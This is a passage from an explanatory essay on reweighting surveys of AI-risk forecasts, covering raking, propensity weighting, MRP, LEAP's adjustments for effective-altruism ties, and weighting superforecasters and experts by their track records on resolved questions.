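| No ties, leading lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| No ties, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

Both totals are now right, but the individual rows may not be. Raking keeps the relationship between the characteristics that existed among the respondents. In this sample, lab staff were more likely than others to have ties, so the weighted sample contains a fairly large group of lab staff with ties. Each of the group's four members gets a weight of about 1.2, although the organiser set out to reduce the influence of people with ties. If the group were really 1% of the population, its members would have almost five times the influence they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that ignoring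 such combinations can cause severe bias.

Raking can also fail to converge on a set of weights when an organiser uses too many characteristics for the sample size. *Bayes-raking* (2019) proposes ways to choose the characteristics and guarantee convergence.

### Modelling who responds, or what they would say

**Inverse-propensity weighting** starts from a model of who responds. The organiser looks up characteristics of everyone on the invitation list, including people who never replied, and estimates each person's probability of responding. A respondent with an estimated probability of 5% stands for 20 invitees, and one with 50% stands for two. Cell weighting gives the same result if the organiser uses each cell's response rate as the estimate. A model can handle more characteristics than cell weighting can, as well as ones like age that don't fall into natural categories.

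The method requires individual records on the nonrespondents, and it becomes unstable when some estimated propensities are tiny. A respondent with a propensity of 0.1% would stand for 1,000 people, so one careless answer could dominate the results. Organisers therefore often set a minimum propensity, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey about AI that had the necessary records. The researchers knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier AI use of everyone they contacted. They set the minimum estimated probability of responding at 2%, so no respondent counted for more than 50 people. Weighting hardly changed their main findings. Earlier use of AI is an unusually good variable for weighting because it is closely related to the survey's subject. But the findings they checked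 were relationships between variables, which are often less sensitive to who responds than the level of an opinion is. If every sceptic were half as likely to respond as other scientists, the survey would overstate enthusiasm but might still find, correctly, that younger scientists were more enthusiastic than older ones.

**Multilevel regression with poststratification** models the answers themselves. The organiser uses the responses to predict what people in each cell would say, then averages the predictions according to the number of people in each cell. For a cell with few respondents, the model mixes their answers with what it would expect from similar people elsewhere. Suppose four lab staff with ties give an average of 40%, and the model would otherwise predict 15% for them. If individual answers within a cell have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and cells typically differ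 from their predictions by 10, the two sources get weights of

4 ÷ 20² = 0.01 for the respondents and 1 ÷ 10² = 0.01 for the prediction

The four respondents' answers together count as much as the prediction, so the estimate is 27.5%. With 36 respondents, the answers would count nine times as much as the prediction, and the estimate would be 37.5%.

This allows an organiser to use thousands of cells, including cells with no respondents. Researchers used the method to predict state results in the 2012 US presidential election fairly well from a huge and very unrepresentative sample of Xbox players. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used 117,844 cells to estimate the 2020 result from Twitter users' posts. They report that their estimates were about as accurate as the polling site FiveThirtyEight's.

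Anyone reweighting forecasts of AI risk lacks two kinds of data that helped these pollsters. The first is the size of every cell, which their method still requires. Censuses provide this for American adults, but there is no equivalent source for AI researchers. The second is a record of people's earlier views. Cerina and Duch could include how people voted in 2016, which is closely related to how they would vote in 2020. For AI risk, the equivalent would be a record of what every researcher on the list thought about the subject four years ago.

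Cerina and Duch also add a correction to the model for samples in which people's opinions affect whether they take part. In simulations, the corrected model did better than the ordinary method, and often about as well as a random sample. Such a correction usually requires an outside estimate of how common each opinion is. Election pollsters can get a rough estimate from the previous result, but for AI risk this is the number the survey is supposed to find.

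An organiser can also combine a model of who responds with a model of what they say, so that the estimate is right if either model is right. But all these methods require some facts about the target population, and none are available for the XPT. For example, nobody knows how many AI experts in general have attended an effective altruism meetup, so there is no total to weight the XPT's experts to.

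### LEAP's weights

Murphy and colleagues used raking to reweight the answers by years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, field of expertise, ties to effective altruism and employment at a leading AI lab. They took the target totals for these traits from their initial invitation list. People who joined through a recommendation or a later expansion of the list don't affect these totals, but their answers still count.

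For field of expertise, the organisers chose the totals instead of copying them from the list. They gave computer science, economics, industry and policy a quarter of the weight each, although industry was 36% of the list and policy 16%. The published medians therefore describe a panel in which the four fields count equally, which is a reasonable target population but differs from the people LEAP invited.

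Murphy and colleagues defined ties to effective altruism broadly because they wanted an upper limit on the number of people with ties. The definition includes people who endorse the movement publicly or identify with it, and anyone who has received funding connected with it or whose employer has. It also includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or on catastrophic or existential risks, even if they have no connection with the movement.

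A broad definition does no harm if the organisers apply it equally to respondents and nonrespondents. But people's own descriptions of themselves are easier to get once they have joined. If LEAP learned about some respondents' ties from these descriptions, the 28% would be too high relative to the 14%, and the weights would overcorrect.

The weights had these effects on the first wave:

| Characteristic | Target | Respondents | After weighting |
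|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Industry | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Raking greatly reduced the largest gaps. It should match every total exactly if run to convergence, but here it left small discrepancies. People with ties went from twice their target share to slightly below it, and the share with a postgraduate degree moved further from its target. Capping the largest weights could have this effect. These discrepancies matter less than the reliance on a few lab employees, each of whom has to count about twice to raise the group's share from 8% to 16%.

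### How far the medians moved

Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians on every question in the first three waves. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts on that question, because the questions used different units. The table gives the results for experts.

| Wave | Largest fall | Middle half of the changes | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
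| 1: general progress | −0.24 | −0.07 to 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2: science | −0.38 | 0 to 0 | 0.19 |
| 3: adoption and social effects | −0.23 | −0.09 to 0 | 0.28 |

In each wave the typical question did not move at all, and Murphy and colleagues conclude that weighting does not substantially change any of their results. That seems fair for the questions they asked, which covered things like electricity use and AI companions. (Their statistical tests of whether two groups differ use the unweighted answers, so those tests still give people with ties 28% of the say.)

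The same does not necessarily apply to catastrophe. A few very high answers can make the standard deviation much larger than the median, so dividing by it makes changes in small probabilities look tiny. On the ESPAI's extinction questions, the standard deviation was more than 20 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a fall in the median from 5% to 2.5% would halve the estimate of the risk but appear in the table as −0.125, only about half the size of the largest falls in Waves 1 and 3.

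Ties to effective altruism should also affect forecasts of catastrophe more than forecasts of electricity use. The movement has argued for years that AI could kill everyone, and LEAP's definition of these ties picks out people who work on the problem. The same weights could therefore noticeably lower a forecast of catastrophe while leaving a forecast of electricity use unchanged.

The obvious check is to compare the weighted and unweighted medians from Wave 9, which covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on that wave doesn't include this comparison or separate medians for experts with and without ties. LEAP reports weighted results by default, so the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is presumably weighted.

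If the shares were still 28% and 14%, the correction for ties alone could have lowered the median no further than the 42nd percentile of the raw answers. In the most extreme case, every expert with ties answered above the weighted median. Everyone below it would then have a weight of 1.194, so about 42 of every 100 respondents (50 ÷ 1.194) would make up half the total weight. On a question where many people give the same round number, even this shift might leave the median unchanged.

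The institute could settle the matter with little extra work by publishing two more medians for each question. Knowing how the weights have changed since 2025 would also help, because a panel that has lost many members may need larger weights.

### Larger effects among economists

The eight-hour survey of economists' forecasts, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, needed much heavier weights than LEAP's first waves did to correct for ties. It had too few senior people, and only 35% of its 69 economists were based in North America, compared with 55% of the recruitment list.

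The sample was so small that the organisers could weight on only two characteristics, experience and continent, and they merged each into three categories. They chose the variables with the largest gaps and avoided ones that largely duplicate each other, as age and experience do. They left out age and citations, although the sample was badly unbalanced on both. They did not weight the groups of AI experts in the same survey, 52 people in total, because those groups were even smaller.

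The largest weight was 12.9 times the smallest, and one economist accounted for about 6% of the group's total weight. Correcting only for experience would reduce the effective sample size from 69 to about 46.

| Economists' median forecast | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| US growth per year to 2030, no scenario | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| US growth per year to 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 3.3% |
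| US growth per year to 2050, rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, no scenario | 60% | 58.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid AI progress | 58% | 55% |

Weighting made the growth forecasts less dramatic and the employment forecasts more dramatic. The change in the employment forecasts is the opposite of what we would expect if senior economists were simply more sceptical about AI.

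The organisers point out that even the larger changes are well within the economists' own ranges of uncertainty, but a median can be seriously biased and still lie within a wide range. The share of adults in the labour force was 62.6% in 2025. For 2050 under rapid progress, the unweighted forecast implies a fall of 4.6 points and the weighted one a fall of 7.6, a difference that would matter to a government planning for the lost tax revenue. But with an effective sample this small, some of that difference may come from a few heavily weighted people.

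### Differences within a group

Weighting assumes that, within each cell, the people who responded are like a random sample of those who did not. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) states the condition slightly more generally, requiring that everyone in a cell have the same relative chance of ending up in the sample. If worried economists answer more readily than unworried economists of the same age, sex and experience, weights based on those variables will not correct for it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their variables may not capture all the differences in opinion.

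Some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI affect willingness to take part in research that involves it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports on people who were asked whether they would join a survey panel that involves both humans and AI. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably would not, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.13. They were also more often men and leaned further to the right, but the two groups did not differ in education. Weighting by education would therefore not reduce the gap in attitudes, and weighting by gender or politics would remove only the part linked to them. However, these people only stated an intention, and an invitation to work alongside AI may put off its critics more than an ordinary survey would.

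Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose that staff at leading labs would give an average forecast of 10% if they all answered, but that the ones who do answer are mostly safety researchers, who give 25%. Everyone else gives 7%, whether they respond or not. With LEAP's shares, the true mean is

0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 7% = 7.5%

The raw mean is 0.08 × 25% + 0.92 × 7%, or 8.4%, and the weighted mean is 0.18 × 25% + 0.82 × 7%, or 10.2%. The weighting makes the sample look representative but triples the error.

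Since the organiser can't see differences like these, the best available approach is to ask how large they would have to be to matter. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and the ratio r from the earlier calculations can serve for it. Suppose 80% of respondents with ties to effective altruism and 35% of the others are concerned about AI. The raw share is then 47.6%, and weighting reduces it to 41.3%. Now suppose that, within each group, concerned people were r times as likely to respond as unconcerned people. Dividing each group's odds by r and then combining the groups in their proper proportions gives these results:

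| r within each group | Concerned, people with ties | Concerned, everyone else | Concerned, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 86% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 28% |

Weighting lowered the estimate by 6.3 points. An r of only about 1.35 within the groups would lower it by the same amount again, and this would not show up in the weights. So the published claim that weighting barely changed a result is weak evidence that nonresponse did not matter. The organiser may just have weighted on characteristics that have little to do with the opinion.

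The median is less sensitive to such differences in this case. In the invented set of 100 answers, the weighted median would fall below 5% only if people who answer 5% or more were at least 1.9 times as likely to respond as people in the same group who answer 1%. It would rise to 10% only if people who answer below 10% were almost twice as likely to respond as the rest. An organiser could publish these two thresholds next to the median so that readers can decide whether a ratio of nearly 2 is believable.

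Statisticians have more general versions of the same idea. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) gives a method for calculating how strong an unmeasured characteristic would have to be to change a weighted estimate. Researchers can compare that with the strength of the characteristics they did measure. In LEAP, for example, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. A result is fairly safe if only an unmeasured characteristic much stronger than this could overturn it, but not if one half as strong could.

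### Removing bias or discarding knowledge

Halving the influence of people with ties to effective altruism is easy to defend if the aim is to represent the people LEAP invited. An organiser would do the same for Europeans or people under 30 if they were overrepresented among the respondents.

Reweighting is harder to defend as a way of making forecasts more accurate. Suppose heart specialists are 14% of a country's doctors but 28% of those who answer a survey about heart attacks. Giving their answers less weight produces a better estimate of what doctors think, but quite possibly a worse estimate of how many people will have heart attacks. LEAP's definition of ties includes everyone who specialises in AI safety, so on a question about catastrophe the weights reduce the influence of many of the people who have studied it most.

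The comparison with heart specialists has limits. Cardiologists see patients who have had heart attacks, and they find out about their own mistakes. No AI safety researcher has seen an AI catastrophe, and self-selection into the field and shared social circles may both have raised their estimates. These are reasons not to treat the group's high estimates as settled knowledge, but they don't justify a weight of 0.5, which comes from a headcount of the invitation list. If the list had contained twice as many safety researchers, their weight would have been 1, without any change in what they knew about AI. Deciding how far to trust them requires evidence about their judgement, such as a forecasting record.

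The choice of variables can also bias the result. LEAP measures ties to one movement whose members tend to take extinction seriously. It has no equivalent variable for people who have publicly dismissed the risk or whose circles see it as a distraction from present harms. If such people were also keen to join, LEAP's weights would not directly correct for it. An organiser who weights on affiliations with one side should also measure affiliations with the other.

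Splitting the definition would also help. Someone who attends effective altruism events and works on malaria differs from someone who tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has never attended such an event. With separate categories, an organiser could correct for membership of a social movement without also giving less weight to technical specialists.

Most of the argument becomes unnecessary if the organiser publishes each group's answers separately. In the worked example, the mean for any mixture is

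5% + 15 percentage points × share of people with ties

A reader who would give the specialists no weight gets 5%, one who accepts their share of the invitation list gets 7.1%, and one who would give them half the weight gets 12.5%. Medians don't combine this way, so for readers to apply their own weights to those, the organiser would have to publish how many people in each group gave each answer, as in the table for the 100 invented respondents.

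## Weighting forecasters by their record

Publishing each group's answers separately leaves readers to decide whom to trust. A reader who wants a more accurate view of AI, regardless of what any profession believes, would naturally start with each forecaster's track record.

### Turning scores into weights

Marta and Joel forecast the same five events, and only the first two happen. The penalty for each forecast is its Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

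| Event happens | Marta | Joel | Marta's penalty | Joel's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Yes | 70% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| No | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| No | 10% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| No | 30% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.048 | 0.178 |

A simple way to turn these scores into weights is to divide 1 by each score. That gives 20.8 for Marta and 5.6 for Joel, or 79% and 21% of the total. If Marta gives a sixth event a 10% chance and Joel gives it 40%, their plain average is 25% and their weighted average is 16%.

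Five questions are far too few to set the weights reliably. If the fifth event had happened, Marta's average penalty would have been 0.128, her weight 58% and the combined forecast about 23%. When forecasters have short records, an organiser should therefore move their weights partway back towards equality.

Scores are also comparable only if people answer the same questions. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will have an excellent Brier score, and XPT participants chose many of the questions they answered. Murmann and Beisemann point out that the usual score averages a forecaster's errors over all the days a question is open and ignores when the forecaster got it right. Most of the value of forecasting a dangerous technology may come from being right early.

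On ordinary tournament questions, favouring people with good records clearly works. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), crowds of elite forecasters did much better than crowds of less accurate forecasters that were three times as large. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, recommend weighted averages of log-odds. Samotsvety also averaged log-odds, but with equal weights. For Marta and Joel's sixth event, the weighted method gives 14% instead of 16%.

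A panel of superforecasters is an extreme case of accuracy weighting, in which everyone below a cut-off gets a weight of zero.

### The 38 resolved questions

The XPT offers the most direct evidence on whether the superforecasters or the experts deserve more weight. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its assessment of the 38 resolved questions, four of which concerned what AI systems would achieve. Three were about scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

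| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on all four questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark between 2021 and 2023.

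On climate technology, the errors went the other way. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

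Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so on these questions combining many forecasts mattered far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

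### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute looked for agreement about long-run risk among the more accurate forecasters, which would have given readers a reason to prefer their figure. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

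The correlation in a small sample can be near zero even when the true correlation is not. The margin of error would be about ±0.15 if all 169 participants had scores, and about ±0.38 for the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction. Luck also affects accuracy scores, which tends to weaken the measured correlation between skill and risk estimates. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.15. The XPT results therefore make a strong relationship unlikely but are consistent with a modest one in either direction.

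The test also combined questions on AI with questions on nuclear weapons and hydrogen. The group that did better on the AI questions also gave higher risk estimates, but the two groups differ in many other ways. It would be more useful to know whether the experts who best predicted the AI results were more worried than the other experts. With about 30 people and four AI outcomes, even that comparison would be very uncertain.

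The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts differ clearly on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards teams of forecasters for predicting each other's median answer, avoids the wait for outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest estimates. Teams that can't communicate can't agree on an arbitrary number, so each has to guess what the other will find obvious. If each expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best guess at the other's answer is its own most accurate estimate.

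*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with known outcomes. It randomly assigned people to be scored against either other forecasters' answers or the actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people think carefully, though it can't rule out a mistake that forecasters share with the people they are scored against.

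Two teams might also expect each other to aim for something other than accuracy. XPT participants had all received the same list of earlier estimates, most of them 5%, so anyone trying to guess other people's answers would have had good reason to stay near 5%, whatever they thought of the evidence for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the XPT, among both experts and superforecasters, those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. They may have listened to both sides and thought harder, in which case their lower estimates deserve extra weight.

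But the pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose a panel's median estimate is 1%, and each member's guess at the median is halfway between the true median and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% guesses 0.75% and misses by 0.25 points. Someone who puts it at 30% guesses 15.5% and misses by 14.5 points. Nobody below the median can miss by more than 0.5 points, since no forecast can be lower than zero. If the organiser measures errors in percentage points, people with low estimates will look like better predictors even if every member is equally bad at guessing what others think.

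Measuring errors as ratios would remove this advantage, but reciprocal scoring would still favour people whose own opinions were near the middle, so it may reward conformity. A forecaster who is right about a danger that everyone else dismisses can score well only by setting that opinion aside when predicting the others' forecasts. Superforecasters have a further advantage when they predict one another, because many have discussed forecasts together for years.

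The 38 resolved questions could help decide between these readings. The first reading would gain a lot of support if people who predicted opinion well also predicted events well, and still gave lower risks after an adjustment for how far their own views were from the median.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP's first forecasts are only about a year old, but AI has progressed so quickly that several can already be compared with what happened.

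| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved, November 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | experts 75% by 2030, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
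| AI forecasts better than a superforecaster baseline | superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | statistical tie in July 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another. Alpöge announced the proof, about 17 million lines of code, on 20 November, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. In September, AI also seems to have solved a third, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that formal validation could take several years.

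If we count this as a success for AI, the median expert's forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.81 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2030. The 60% forecast for 2040 has a penalty of only 0.16, but it allowed 15 years for something that took about one.

Some of the forecasts may have been low because of the prize rules. According to LEAP's report on that wave, many of the more doubtful respondents pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. Anyone who took the question to depend on the award could have given 2027 a very low chance and been right. The proof came out as code with no paper to explain it, so the two years may not have started.

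Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the result doesn't help rank the groups, but it does distinguish between individuals. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, for a penalty of 0.25 or less, while the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less, for a penalty of at least 0.81. Machine learning researchers had been even more doubtful. Todd quotes a 2024 ESPAI result in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

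The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. The new record was five problems solved, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time and that earlier models had together already solved three.

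LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked panellists to predict the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. This horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

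*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. That figure is for 50% success on a newer and harder set of tasks, so it is not comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours. The report also finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has kept the same pace, it passed six hours by the end of August, and all three groups' forecasts were much too low.

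Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but the scorecard includes Todd's own misses, such as giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. Todd also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

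The superforecasters did not always expect slower AI progress than the experts. They expected AI to overtake their own profession sooner than the experts did, and even that forecast, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, looks too late. The institute announced in July that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline was a snapshot from July 2024, when superforecasters were working largely alone. That objection doesn't apply to live contests. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

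Most of these questions test whether a forecaster expected the rapid progress of 2024 to continue or to slow. A person who expected it to continue would have done well on mathematics, programming and time horizons alike. A dozen such results may therefore amount to only one or two independent tests, which a forecaster could have passed by luck.

### Who changed their minds

LEAP also repeated a first-wave question nine months later, making it possible to see who learned from events. The question used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*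 reports the average level each group expected.

| Group | Wave 1 (mid-2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by half. The figures cover only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the shift, though people who left might have revised their views differently. Most people moved very little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

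Four months of argument in the XPT had hardly changed anyone's views. Nine months of AI progress had a clearer effect on LEAP's superforecasters, who may find results more persuasive than reasoning. But the scale measures AI's impact, whether good or bad, so these revisions don't show that the superforecasters became more worried about extinction.

The revisions also make past records harder to use. Weights based on the 2022 forecasts would penalise superforecasters for an opinion that many of them have since changed. By Wave 8, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the date the experts gave. Their median forecast for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that happens this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. A forecaster whose first estimates are too low but who updates quickly deserves more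 trust on the next question than their last score suggests.

### From elections to extinction

The tournaments that identified superforecasters asked about events between a few weeks and several months away, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) notes. A forecast for 2100 covers more than 70 years. Skill could carry over, since skilled forecasters check base rates, consider several viewpoints and avoid careless mistakes on any question. But forecasters get feedback on their predictions about elections and wars, and they have had none on predictions about human extinction.

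Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who favour more forecasting of existential risk, acknowledge that the gains may be limited to questions one to five years ahead. Even within that range, good general forecasters may not outperform experts in the experts' own field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviewed the available studies and found the evidence unclear.

Choosing people by geopolitical accuracy creates a selection effect if those who pass the test view AI differently from equally careful people who never took it. One difference could be a habit of predicting little change. For example, two forecasters might know nothing about the individual questions, but one always gives change a 5% chance and the other always gives it 20%.

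| Share of questions on which change happens | Average penalty for always saying 5% | Average penalty for always saying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| 12.5% | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 30% | 0.273 | 0.220 |

Suppose one forecaster tends to expect little change and another tends to expect more. A tournament on questions where change is rare will select the first, who will then do worse than the second in a field where change is common. Real superforecasters adjust to each question far better than these two, but they did expect less change than the experts on both AI and climate technology.

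Murphy and colleagues found evidence against a strong effect. They grouped members of the public on the LEAP panel by their accuracy in other studies, and found that accurate people did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than inaccurate ones. This suggests that forecasting accuracy alone doesn't lead people to expect less of AI. The superforecasters' caution in 2022 might instead have come from the extreme cut-off used to select them, or from ideas that circulate in a small community. They have since overtaken the experts on some AI questions, so any lean towards caution has probably weakened, at least on how fast AI will progress.

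AI models provide a newer test of how much short-run skill determines long-run views. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, with general models about six months behind, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned four general models in September 2026, and their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%. The XPT's superforecasters had put it at 2.13% four years earlier. The comparison is loose because the dates differ, but forecasters with nearly the same skill on short-run questions can apparently disagree widely on this one.

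### Choosing the weights

In the XPT, the experts' median forecast for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The table treats each group as a single forecaster and combines the two figures in several defensible ways to show how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | Weight on experts | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average | 50% | 1.7% |
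| Equal weights, average of log-odds | 50% | 1.1% |
| Record on all 38 questions | about 50% | about 1.7% |
| Brier score on the Olympiad question | 53% | 1.8% |
| Bayes' rule, four AI outcomes counted as one | 74% | 2.3% |
| Bayes' rule, four AI outcomes counted separately | 98% | 3.0% |

A reader who starts with equal trust in both groups can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. The experts gave the Olympiad medal 8.6% and the other group gave it 2.3%, which favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. The Brier score hardly separates the groups here, with penalties of 0.84 and 0.95, because both forecasts were very wrong. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI outcomes favours the experts by about 65 to 1. Since the four results mostly reflect one fact about the pace of AI, it is more reasonable to count them as roughly one result, which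 favours the experts by a little under 3 to 1.

Even that assumes that a group which was less wrong about test scores is also more likely to be right about extinction, and the near-zero correlation in the XPT does not support this. Weighting by record on similar questions is well worth doing for forecasts of next year's AI capabilities, but equal weights are easier to defend for extinction. But the result then depends on how the organiser divides people into groups. Weighting each person equally, instead of each group, would give the 88 superforecasters three times the total weight of the 29 AI experts and lower the ordinary average to about 1%.

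Reporting the groups separately avoids these choices and shows the disagreement. A government that would act at 1% needs to know that one group's estimate is well above that level and the other's is well below it, which a combined 1.7% does not show. Organisers could also rank the panel by accuracy on AI questions, divide it into quarters, and publish the median forecast for each, so that readers can see whether forecasts vary with accuracy.

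Anyone who publishes a single weighted figure should choose the weighting rule before seeing the forecasts. The methods in the table give results from 1.1% to 3.0%, so an organiser who chooses afterwards could sincerely prefer the method that supports what they already believed.
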